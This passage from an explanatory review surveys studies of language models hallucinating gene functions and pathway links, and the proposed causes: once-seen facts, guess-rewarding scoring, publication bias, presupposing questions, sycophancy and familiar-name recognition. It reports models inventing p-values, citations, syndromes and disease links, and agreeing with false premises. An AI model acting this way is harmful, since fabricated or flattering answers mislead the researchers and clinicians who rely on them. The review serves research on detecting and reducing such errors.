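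Some of the failures also reflect how the databases name pathways. GPT-4.1 reached 79.4% support on lists drawn from KEGG but only 58.8% on those from Reactome. KEGG's titles are short and common in the literature, while Reactome divides biology into many narrow events with long titles. The model tended to answer with the short names even when the genes came from Reactome, and the pathways with those names often contained different genes. A biologist might accept some of these answers as roughly right.

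The pathways a user sees depend partly on chance details of the request. For 60 of the lists, Ye reordered the same genes and asked again. GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. On average, 68% of the pathways named in either answer appeared in both, about the same as after removing a fifth of the genes. The model usually kept the main pathway and replaced a secondary one. The subset contains a disproportionate share of difficult lists, but shuffling had a similar effect on the easy ones.

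Ye counts a pathway as supported if at least three genes on the list belong to it, which is different from checking each gene's link to the pathway. If only two genes on a list belong to interferon signalling, the pathway counts as unsupported, even though the databases record both genes as members. A pathway with three members on the list passes even if the model's explanation also cites a fourth gene that doesn't belong. Ye also drew every gene from the databases, so the test includes no genes without a recorded pathway.

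### An audit that found no hallucinations

*Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of zero, but by a much more lenient criterion. The team gave three generations of OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, lists of 3 to 200 human genes and asked what functions the genes have in common. Some prompts contained only the gene symbols, and others added a short description of each gene. For GPT-3.5, the team checked every term that GO did not record for any gene in the list, and counted it as valid if it reasonably described at least one of the genes. They were "unable to detect any true hallucinations".

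The mismatches with GO involved three kinds of term. Some were terms GO had since retired. In others, GPT-3.5 wrote "regulation of collagen metabolism" where GO lists collagen metabolism. The rest were debatable classifications, such as glucose transport for a list that includes SLC37A4, whose protein carries glucose-6-phosphate, a derivative of glucose. Joachimiak and colleagues reasonably treat these as near misses, but an audit of individual gene–pathway links would have to distinguish regulating a process from taking part in it.

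GPT-4.1's claim about interferon signalling would easily pass this test, because it describes two of the genes. The test is also too lenient to reveal a weakness that Joachimiak and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. They prompted the models to include only statistically over-represented terms, but many of the returned terms were not over-represented. The models also made up p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, sometimes unprompted. One answer described a function as not "statistically significant enough to be included", although the model had not run a test.

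The finding of no hallucinations applies only to the lists of terms. Each answer also contained a prose summary and proposed mechanism, where a model would explain how a particular gene fits in. Joachimiak and colleagues did not evaluate this text systematically. They found many of the narratives plausible and even compelling, but warned that the risk of hallucination is higher in open-ended prose than in a constrained list.

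A more recent paper, *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, replaces the human judgement with a calculation. The method turns a proposed function and its summary into an embedding, a list of numbers representing their meaning, and tests how similar it is to the gene list. The researchers tested it on functions that GPT-4o proposed for 4,146 GO gene sets, in which they had replaced the genes with random ones in steps of 5%. Such a test can show that a description no longer fits a contaminated list, but like an overlap count, it gives a result for the whole list and can't show which gene the description fails to fit.

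### Convincing explanations for single genes

Doctors looking for the cause of a rare disease need an explanation for one gene at a time. In *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization of causative genes*, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) studied 32 families at a hospital in Riyadh, each with at least one member who had a suspected genetic disease. Sequencing and filtering left an average of 38 genes with a suspicious variant per family. The team gave these genes and the patient's symptoms to a version of GPT-4 with training data up to April 2023, and asked it to rank the genes by how likely they were to cause the symptoms.

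GPT-4 ranked genes well. In all five families whose causative gene was already known, it put that gene in its top five, while the specialized program Exomiser did so in two. Across all families, experts judged 23 of the 155 highly ranked genes to be plausible causes.

The experts also scored GPT-4's explanations out of 5. Truthfulness averaged 3.8, but informativeness (2.2), relevance to the patient's symptoms (2.1) and completeness (1.8) were much lower. An explanation can score well on truthfulness by correctly naming the gene's family, even if it says nothing about the disease. The standard deviation of the truthfulness scores was 1.9, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most explanations must have scored near the top of the scale and a minority near the bottom.

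Kafkas and colleagues were most concerned about explanations that were convincing but had no basis in fact, because only a literature search by an expert reveals them. They describe several:

- GPT-4 wrote that the protein made by GPR107 "has been shown to be a receptor for glucose". The protein does belong to a large family of receptors, and there is evidence that it affects the hormone glucagon, but the reviewers found none that it binds glucose.
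- It ranked SMPD3 first for a patient with Legg-Perthes disease, a hip disorder of childhood, and wrote that the gene is associated with this disease. The reviewers found no such link. Mice without the gene do have a form of dwarfism, which would have been a real, if partial, match to the patient's short stature.
- It described a "TOR3A syndrome" that does not appear in the literature. A related gene, TOR1A, causes a movement disorder.
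- It proposed MYH4 for a patient with deafness. The reviewers found no connection between MYH4 and deafness, but variants in MYH14 cause an inherited form of it.

In the last two cases, GPT-4 seems to have transferred a disease from one gene to another with a similar name and function, an error Kafkas and colleagues saw several times. GPT-4 made similar inferences from gene families in its essays on gene sets, but here it presented the related gene's disease as a finding about the gene itself. The four examples show that a model can rank genes usefully and still invent the reason, but they don't show how often this happens. Kafkas and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring of plausibility was subjective.

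The table sets these definitions beside the one in the 403-sentence audit by Hu and colleagues.

| Study | Unit checked | What counts as passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A sentence about a gene cluster | A reviewer finds evidence for every fact in it | 88% passed |
| Ye | A pathway named for a gene list | At least three genes on the list belong to it | 70.8% passed |
| Joachimiak and colleagues | A function term that GO does not record for the list | It describes any gene on the list | All passed |
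| Kafkas and colleagues | An explanation for one candidate gene | Facts, or reasonable inferences from them, bear it out | 3.8 out of 5 on average |

None of these studies gives a rate of false links or breaks its result down by how much researchers know about each gene.

### Do little-studied genes fare worse?

*SciHorizon-Gene*, the test collection by Huang and colleagues, comes closest to an answer. They generated more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 human genes from NCBI's gene records, GO and PubMed. They tested 27 models, without a search tool, on a sample of 2,710 questions and repeated the multiple-choice questions with the options in different positions. The newest models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025.

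Huang and colleagues used gene names to compare genes by research attention. A gene without a standard symbol gets a provisional one, "LOC" followed by a number, and typically appears in very few papers. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 picked the correct full name for 99% of the named genes but only 36% of the LOC genes. On questions about a gene's chromosome, it scored 69% for named genes and 36% for LOC genes, and on questions about the type of gene, 94% and 54%. Most other models showed similar gaps, and none scored above 37% on the full names of LOC genes.

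These gaps are large, but they overstate how much research attention matters, because a standard symbol often contains clues to the answer. In one sample question, the full name of KLKB1 is kallikrein B1, and the other options are carboxypeptidase B1, cyclin B1 and chymotrypsinogen B1, so matching letters is enough to find the answer. LOC numbers contain no such clue. The sample question on LOC121627821 offers four names that differ only in a serial number, such as "Sharpr-MPRA regulatory region 4003". Whether a model has memorized that number is little evidence of what it knows about biology. The chromosome questions are a fairer comparison because most gene symbols don't reveal the location, although one sample question asks about DYZ1L27, whose symbol includes the Y of its chromosome.

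LOC entries are also a poor match for the genes biologists usually ask about. The entry in the sample question is a regulatory region, a stretch of DNA that influences gene activity, so it has no protein that could take part in a pathway. ANKRD39 has its own symbol and would count as a named gene, even though GO records nothing about its function. The comparison therefore puts some of the least understood proteins in the high-attention group.

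### Questions whose correct answer is "no right answer"

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models notice that information is missing. When the database field for a gene's synonyms or chromosome location was empty, they offered three wrong answers and "no right answer", and counted choosing any of the wrong answers as a hallucination.

| Model | Synonyms: correctly chose "no right answer" | Chromosome: correctly chose "no right answer" |
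|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1% |

Larger and newer models generally did better within a model family, but GPT-4o beat GPT-5 by a wide margin on questions about chromosome location. On the same questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, and the small Llama model almost always chose a wrong location instead of answering that none was right.

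The test does not cover function, so it shows whether a model will reject three wrong locations but not whether it will say that a gene's pathway is unknown. An empty field doesn't always mean a gap in knowledge either. One sample question asks for the chromosome location of COX3, which is well known to have none because it is in mitochondrial DNA. The open-world assumption applies to synonyms as it does in GO, so a model that gives an unrecorded name is not always wrong. But the alternatives in this test belong to other genes, so the scoring is probably right in most cases.

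### Abstracts did not reliably help

Two of the tasks concerned gene function. In one, a model had to list a gene's GO annotations, each with an evidence code, either from memory or with abstracts of papers on the gene in the prompt. Overall, including the abstracts lowered recall, the share of recorded annotations that a model found, and raised the rate of hallucinated terms. GPT-5's score fell from 50 to 36 out of 100 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 48 to 25. A few models improved, including GPT-4 Turbo, which rose from 27 to 37.

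Huang and colleagues describe the additional terms as unsupported, but their scoring tested only whether the terms exist in GO, like the title check in PathGround. They mapped each answer to GO's official terms and synonyms. If a term could not be mapped, they counted it as a hallucination. An accurate phrase copied from an abstract therefore counts as a hallucination if GO words the function differently. If a model assigns a real GO term to the wrong gene, the term lowers precision but doesn't count as a hallucination.

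The instructions may explain part of the fall in recall. The models were told to base their answers on the supplied text, and a few abstracts rarely cover everything that curators have recorded about a gene. A model that followed the instructions would therefore give a shorter list and have lower recall. The result is good evidence that models have difficulty translating prose into a controlled vocabulary, but weak evidence that reading papers makes them invent functions.

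The other task was to summarize what the gene does. The score combined similarity to NCBI's summary with a measure of fluency. Neither part measures whether the summary is true, and the NCBI summary can be out of date, as it is for MMACHC. The scores also hardly distinguish the models. GPT-5 got 35.7, while BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model that did far worse overall, got 37.5.

An older collection of questions, GeneTuring, shows how fast such results can change when a model can look things up. It began in 2023 with 600 questions, according to *GeneGenie*, a paper on a question-answering system that still used GeneTuring as its main standard. For the current version, described in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) put 1,600 questions to ten models and configurations and scored 48,000 answers by hand. They counted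 an answer as a hallucination if the model understood the question but gave a completely wrong answer without admitting that it couldn't answer.

In one task, the models had to convert a gene's Ensembl database identifier into its usual symbol. GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time without web access and right 99% of the time with it. The models seldom responded that they couldn't do this task, though they often did so when asked to align a DNA sequence with a genome. Web access made little difference for questions on single-letter DNA variants, which are sparsely documented online. It helps when the answer is online, but no web page gives the function of a gene whose function is unknown.

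### Names that refer to nothing

Invented names avoid the problem of incomplete databases, because no undiscovered paper can justify an answer about something that doesn't exist. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", some were invented Latin, and some combined a real genus with an invented species, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum". The researchers asked 57 models from 2023 to 2025 to rate how much they knew about each species, and explicitly offered "NA" for names that weren't real.

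The models claimed some knowledge of the invented species in 33.6% of their answers. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 itself correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. By 2025, the better models had become good at rejecting invented names, at least when the prompt gave them that option. But the models only had to rate their knowledge, and the count doesn't include any descriptions they might have written.

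Jung and Gonen (2026) asked more natural questions in *PhantomBench*, and newer models did worse on them. The researchers recombined parts of real terms into more than 60,000 new ones, about half of them medical, and kept only those that didn't occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked whether such a term exists, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the 23 models, wrongly accepted 6% of the terms in a mixed sample. When asked what the term means, it answered instead of abstaining in 42% of cases. The rates for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash were 3% and 33%.

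Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a word for skin inflammation, so a reader can work out what it would mean. Under Jung and Gonen's scheme, a model that openly guesses the meaning from the term's parts counts as abstaining, while one that states the same meaning as fact counts as hallucinating. This is the right distinction for gene functions too. Of 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen inspected by hand, about one in six still contained false information about something related.

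Jung and Gonen also compared invented terms with real but rare ones, which occurred at most 15 times in the same documents. Across combinations of models and questions, abstention rates for invented and rare terms correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common terms. Models therefore seem to treat rare names much like invented ones. They probably also answer too readily about rarely mentioned genes, but this evidence is indirect because the terms were not genes and an answer about a rare real term may be correct.

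### Newer models on links between genes

Tewari, Dahl and colleagues tested more capable models directly on gene links in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to connect the genes in three signalling networks that specialists had assembled from the literature. The networks describe the growth of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue) and the response of cells to stretching. The models recovered 24% to 65% of the reactions in the specialists' networks.

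That range measures only what the models missed. They also proposed many links that the specialists had not included, and the networks from Claude and GPT had more connections than the curated ones. Tewari and colleagues tentatively counted the extra links as false positives, but caution that some may be real interactions the curators left out. Gemini's proposals were generally more precise.

The prompt probably contributed to the extra links. Tewari and colleagues asked for "more than 0" interactions for the genes in each batch and said that available literature should support them, but in the next sentence they asked for "plausible interactions". These instructions didn't allow the answer that a gene has no documented partner on the list, and they blurred the difference between a published link and a likely one. But the task was easier than real research in one respect. As a reviewer pointed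 out, the researchers gave the models exactly the genes in each curated network, so no gene on the list was irrelevant.

The models did best on the most studied parts of the networks. They reliably reproduced the binding of hormones to their receptors and textbook cascades such as PI3K–Akt–mTOR. They were worse at regulation specific to one cell type, and in the third network they largely missed the direct reactions of the proteins that sense stretching, which Tewari and colleagues describe as relatively less characterized. They still recovered 29–65% of that network, compared with 24–60% of the fibroblast one, so the overall figures don't show this weakness. They recovered 64–91% of the core metabolism of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which biologists have studied for decades.

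## Why do models treat a missing link as true?

Models make more mistakes on topics where little has been published, but that doesn't explain why they name a pathway instead of answering that none is known. Researchers have proposed causes in the text a model learns from, in how developers train and score it, and in the wording of the question. Most of the evidence concerns birthdays, athletes and health claims, so showing whether each cause also applies to genes requires separate evidence.

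### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well must also generate false statements, even if its training text contains none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules.

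In this argument, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, about the same share of the language it learned from. The standard training objective pushes models towards this. The proof also uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the first 100 birds that a visitor sees in a forest are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how much of the language consists of facts that the text lacks. A calibrated model therefore has to give some probability to statements it hasn't seen. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of that probability goes to false statements.

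For a training set of n documents, the simplest version of the result is

Hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of possible false statements of that kind. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents. It assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

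Suppose a perfectly calibrated model learns from one million documents, each of which links one gene to one pathway. In 800,000 of them, the link is well known and also appears in other documents. The other 200,000 each contain a link found in no other document, so M is 0.2. About one in five new documents would then contain a link absent from the original million, so about a fifth of the model's output would have to be links it has never seen.

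The correction terms reduce this figure. The last term is only 0.007 here, but the term with F/H can be much larger. Reactome has 2,825 human pathways, so if each gene belonged to exactly one, there would be 2,824 false links for every true one. The F/H term would then be about 0.11, and the guaranteed error rate would fall from 20% to about 9%. If each gene belonged to ten pathways, that term would exceed 1 and the formula would no longer guarantee any errors. The bound is much stronger for the detailed sentences that models tend to write, because a sentence that also names a partner protein, a tissue and a direction of effect has far more false versions than one that names only a pathway.

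In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They derive this by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. The error rate among generated statements is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. If the training text offers no basis for telling a gene's true pathways from false ones, the model can sort them no better than chance, and nearly everything it generates about that gene's pathways will be wrong.

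The theorem applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a broader argument from computability theory that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could decline everything else and never hallucinate. Their theorem therefore explains why a base model generates false links, but not why a finished assistant still gives them when it could decline.

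In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination varies with the share of facts seen only once in training. They reduced it by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it concentrated on facts it had learned well.

For genes, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely is wrong, because a protein's relatives make some pathways more likely than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, adapted the theory to this situation by separating plausible candidates from the many arbitrary ones. If each plausible candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being true, a model will generate nine false candidates for every true one, so its errors and its discoveries both come from generating plausible candidates.

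Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested this by varying the share of once-only examples in the training data. In one experiment, two open models learned to propose a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would give it a specified activity in three cell types. A sequence counted as once-only if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 letters. The larger the share of such sequences, the more often the models found the exact change. The researchers measured the accompanying rise in false answers only in materials science, and with only one of the models. The DNA experiment is more relevant to genes than the birthday example is, but it concerns the activity of DNA sequences, not statements about what a gene does.

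The closest evidence on gene facts is that models are less accurate on genes with provisional "LOC" names. Huang and colleagues attribute this both to less exposure in training and to names with fewer clues. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count how often each fact occurs in a model's training text. Even then, the count could be misleading if it included copies. For example, the withdrawn prediction about ANKRD39 appeared on at least two websites with no additional evidence.

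### Scoring that rewards a guess

After the initial training, developers adjust a model to give better answers and measure their progress with standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to bluff because most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% confident in a pathway scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however low the model's confidence.

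A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess held at 10% confidence scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Abstention still scores 0 and is now the better choice.

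Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The survey and the scoring arithmetic show that models have an incentive to guess. It is less certain that this incentive explains much of the guessing, because they did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. They do point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterwards.

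Nobody has isolated this cause on genes, and the gene tests differ in what they reward. SciHorizon-Gene gives full credit for "no right answer" when a database field is empty. But in the same collection, Huang and colleagues score a summary of a gene's function partly by its similarity to NCBI's text, so "the function is not known" would usually score badly. If developers trained a model on that score, it would learn to describe a function even when none is known.

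On questions with several correct answers, such as which proteins relate to a gene, Huang and colleagues found that models were usually more precise than complete, picking some of the correct options and leaving out others. A simple tendency to guess doesn't explain this result, because models that guessed at every opportunity would have picked more options and made more mistakes. The pressure to guess may therefore be strongest when a question asks for a single answer and the only alternative is to leave it blank.

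### A literature of positive results

Researchers are far more likely to publish an experiment that finds a link than one that finds nothing. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 gene–pathway pairs, 100 of which are truly linked. If their tests detect 80% of the real links and wrongly report a link in 5% of the other pairs, they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If they publish only positive results, the literature will contain 125 links, more than a third of them false, and nothing on the other 875 pairs.

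A model trained on this literature can't distinguish a gene–pathway pair that laboratories tested without finding a link from one that nobody has tested. Its training text contains many sentences stating that one gene regulates another and few stating that a gene has no role in a pathway. Gene Ontology curators don't supply the missing negative results, because they don't apply the NOT modifier to inconclusive results. Publication bias is therefore a likely reason that models state unsupported links as fact. Showing this would require training a model on literature that includes the missing negative results and checking whether it rejects more links.

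Genes with few papers also tend to lack other data from which a model could infer their function. Stoeger and colleagues found that a third of protein-coding genes with an official name were missing some of the 430 features they wanted to use, and that these genes had fewer publications. A survey of human tissues and cell lines had detected no RNA from 6% of genes.

Models may also return to the same names because the literature covers some genes and pathways more than others. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* describes tests in which GPT-4 had to name the gene behind a patient's symptoms. GPT-4 put FOXG1 among its top ten in 22% of the experiments, although FOXG1 was never the diagnosed gene. With one version of the prompt, it never named 88 of the 165 diagnosed genes. GPT-4.1 similarly supplied familiar pathways in Ye's audit. Both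 models favoured particular names more than the input justified, but neither study checked how often those names appeared in the training text.

Even a positive result loses information when a model reduces it to an association. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues point out in *MechPert* (2026) that co-mention is symmetric. If many papers mention genes A and B together, A may control B, B may control A, or a third gene may control both. The count is the same in each case, so it shows neither the direction nor the mechanism that a sentence such as "A activates B" states.

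Boubnovski Martell and colleagues built a system that asks a model for similar genes and also for directed hypotheses, such as which genes control the target. It predicted how cells respond when a gene is disabled better than a system that asks only about similarity. This doesn't show that symmetric co-mention caused the weaker predictions, because the new system also ran each query three times and kept the genes that recurred. In a breakdown for one cell line, this voting accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The final step also averages the results for all the chosen genes without using the direction of the links or distinguishing activation from repression. The point about co-mention is logically sound, but it hasn't been shown to explain what models do with genes.

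### Questions that assume the answer

The question "How does gene X act in pathway Y?" assumes that X acts in Y. To answer that no such link is known, a model has to reject that assumption. ChatGPT did not do this when asked about MGAT5 and rheumatoid arthritis.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured how much the wording of a request matters. They turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five increasingly insistent requests. For ANKRD39, the mildest would be "Does ANKRD39 take part in DNA repair?" and the strongest would demand a report, with citations, on how it does. They tested models that can work through a problem in writing before answering, running each model with this reasoning reduced or off and again with it turned up.

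Reasoning improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of false assumptions unchallenged. For the most insistent requests, they left 37% to 70% unchallenged. The models agreed more often as the wording grew stronger, whether the claim was true or false, so their answers depended on the wording as well as on what they had learned about the subject.

Most of these claims were clearly true or false, whereas an unsupported gene–pathway link is neither. The closest match is a smaller group of claims with a mixed verdict, for which Sathyanathan and colleagues counted only a neutral response as correct. With reasoning on, the models gave a neutral response to only 4% to 18% of the requests. Reasoning made them more decisive, which helps when a claim is false but not when the evidence is inconclusive.

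The same team read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before giving its answer. In about 12%, it fabricated evidence, almost always in response to one of the two strongest kinds of request. Demanding citations may therefore make a model more likely to invent them.

Wording also mattered in the tests on invented terms. Six widely used models failed 16% of the time when asked whether a term exists and 33% of the time when asked what it means. They did worse on some open questions, such as which three things are most similar to the term, than on questions about a date or place. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. Questions about a gene's role or partners are open in the same way.

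One explanation for this compliance is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) attribute it to training on human judgements, and warn life scientists that a model may endorse an interpretation when they ask it for criticism. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings would reward agreement. But a model can also accept a question's premise without being sycophantic, because questions in its training text usually have answers. Sathyanathan and colleagues favour sycophancy but did not test the two explanations separately.

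No comparable experiment has varied the wording of a question about a gene's pathway. Existing gene studies do show that giving a model an explicit way to decline can work. When the prompt included a phrase for declining, GPT-4 declined to name most random gene lists. These studies also show that asking for several answers doesn't by itself force a model to invent some. In Ye's audit, the prompt asked GPT-4.1 for three to five pathways per list, and enrichment analysis returned five for each, nearly all of them supported, so there were enough to meet the request.

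### Familiar names

A model needs some internal signal that it doesn't know a subject in order to decline questions about it. Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into components that researchers can interpret. They found components that distinguish athletes or films the model recognizes from those it doesn't. When they changed these components, the model refused questions about subjects it knew, or invented attributes of unknown subjects that it would otherwise have declined to describe. This is evidence that the components influence whether the model answers, and don't just correlate with it.

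*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. As a result, the model can answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he did not write.

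This kind of misfire would explain errors about well-studied genes. MGAT5, for example, is a familiar gene with no well-supported link to rheumatoid arthritis, and a signal that indicates only that the gene is known would not stop a model from describing such a link. However, both teams studied people and similar subjects, not gene symbols.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that gene names trigger recall. Five recent models answered multiple-choice questions about biological datasets without seeing the data. With the real gene names, they still answered 85% correctly. With the names replaced, accuracy fell to 22% for the Claude models and 20% for the GPT models, about the level of random guessing among four options. The comparison covers only nine questions, and the recalled answers were mostly right. It shows that models can answer from gene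 names instead of data, but not what they do when they have no finding to recall.

In a variant with hidden names, the gene in question was also deleted from the dataset. The models checked the three other options, found that none fitted, and chose the missing gene by elimination, so the lack of data on that gene counted in its favour.

A model can also mistake one gene for another. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to work out how reducing the activity of CD3EAP affects another gene, RPTOR. The model confused CD3EAP with calpastatin, an unrelated protein that inhibits certain enzymes, and from that inferred a drop in RPTOR. An expert found some of the intermediate steps plausible, but the conclusion had no support because it depended on the wrong protein. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues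 describe a similar confusion over NVL (short for "nuclear VCP-like"). NVL helps to build ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, while its relative VCP helps to dispose of faulty proteins. A system based on similarity treated NVL like VCP, and the response it predicted correlated at −0.67 with the measured one.

A model may not recognize the gene ANKRD39 but still recognize the prefix ANKRD, which occurs in the names of many related genes. That may be enough to suppress "I don't know", which would explain why models so readily extend a family's function to all its members, but nobody has tested this. Additional biomedical training doesn't have a consistent effect on how often models describe terms that don't exist. When Jung and Gonen tested models on invented medical terms, the biomedical model BioMistral described 76% of them, compared with 67% for the general model it derives from. MedGemma,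 another medical model, described 47%, compared with 90% for its general counterpart.

### Lost hedges

Some unsupported links begin as cautious statements in real papers. A paper may report that losing a gene reduced a pathway's activity in one type of cell, and a summary may then state that the gene regulates the pathway. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as an overgeneralization if, for example, it turned a finding about the people in a study into one about people in general, or a past-tense result into a present-tense one.

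Most of the models generalized more broadly than the papers they summarized, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization as summaries by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. A broad statement isn't necessarily false, though, and the texts came from general science and medical journals, not from a collection of papers on gene function.

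In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that the protein made by the gene SHOC2 "is a scaffold protein", both from memory and with abstracts in the prompt. According to NCBI's summary, the protein "may function as a scaffold" in a signalling cascade that starts with the protein RAS. The stronger wording may well be justified, because the abstracts describe how the protein forms a complex that activates the next protein in the cascade. NCBI's summary could be out of date, as its summary of MMACHC is. With the abstracts, GPT-4o also kept a "may" in a remark on cancer treatment. A stronger claim counts as a lost hedge only if it exceeds all the available evidence, not just one cautious summary of it.

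Hedges can also disappear before training. If a website copies a database entry and drops the word "predicted", the training data then includes the link as a plain statement. Kalai and colleagues list such errors in the training text as a separate source of hallucination, because a model that learns them correctly will repeat them. Lost hedges can explain why a model states a weakly supported link as fact, but not why it links a gene to a pathway when no document connects the two.

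### Telling the causes apart

Comparing well-studied genes with little-studied ones can't separate these causes. Little-studied genes have fewer papers, and often less familiar names and fewer recorded negative results, so several causes predict the same difference. An experiment would have to change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. It should measure the share of answers that state an unsupported link without marking it as a guess.

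| Change one condition | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Repeat some gene facts in the training text and state others once | Fewer unsupported links about genes whose facts recur |
| Add a penalty for wrong answers during training | More abstentions with the same underlying knowledge |
| Add negative results to the training text | More rejections of links that laboratories tested and did not find |
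| Ask "Is there evidence that X acts in Y?" instead of "How does X act in Y?" | Fewer unsupported links for the same genes |
| Invent gene symbols, some with a familiar family prefix | More descriptions of the symbols with the prefix |
| Supply an abstract with and without its "may" | Equally firm answers in both cases |

The first three experiments require training a model, which is feasible with small models and invented genes whose complete "literature" the researchers would control. Uzunoglu and colleagues used a similar design in materials science, varying the share of examples that appeared only once while keeping the diversity of the training set constant. The other three need only existing models and a list of genes whose GO records contain only ND codes.

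Results on invented terms suggest that missing knowledge can't be the only cause. Models had equally little information about a term however the question was worded, so the wording must account for the difference in their answers. If gene symbols showed the same difference, a researcher could test for sycophancy by repeating the question that assumes the link, with a note that the user doubts it. A sycophantic model should then reject links it had previously explained, including some that experiments support. If the model had only been following the form of the question, the note should make little difference.

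## Does a convincing explanation predict the experiment?

Checking an explanation against the literature shows only whether someone has already published its claims. A stricter test is to have the model predict the result of an experiment and compare the prediction with the measurement. Perturbation experiments are well suited to this. In a common type called Perturb-seq, biologists reduce the activity of one gene in living cells, then measure how much RNA the cells make from thousands of other genes. A gene is differentially expressed if the amount of its RNA changes by more than chance would explain. Each experiment can therefore test thousands of predictions about whether suppressing gene A in a particular cell line changes the expression of gene B.

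### PerturbQA

Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025) introduced PerturbQA, a collection of such questions, in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*. It covers four human cell lines: K562 and Jurkat (both from leukaemias), HepG2 (from a liver cancer) and RPE1 (from the retina). It has 614,479 questions on whether a gene's expression changes and 84,550 on the direction of the change. Wu and colleagues reserved about a quarter of the suppressed genes for testing, so the training examples include no results from suppressing those genes.

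Memorized facts help little with these questions. Only about 3% of the gene pairs in the test physically interact in any animal, and about 20% share even a broad annotation. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

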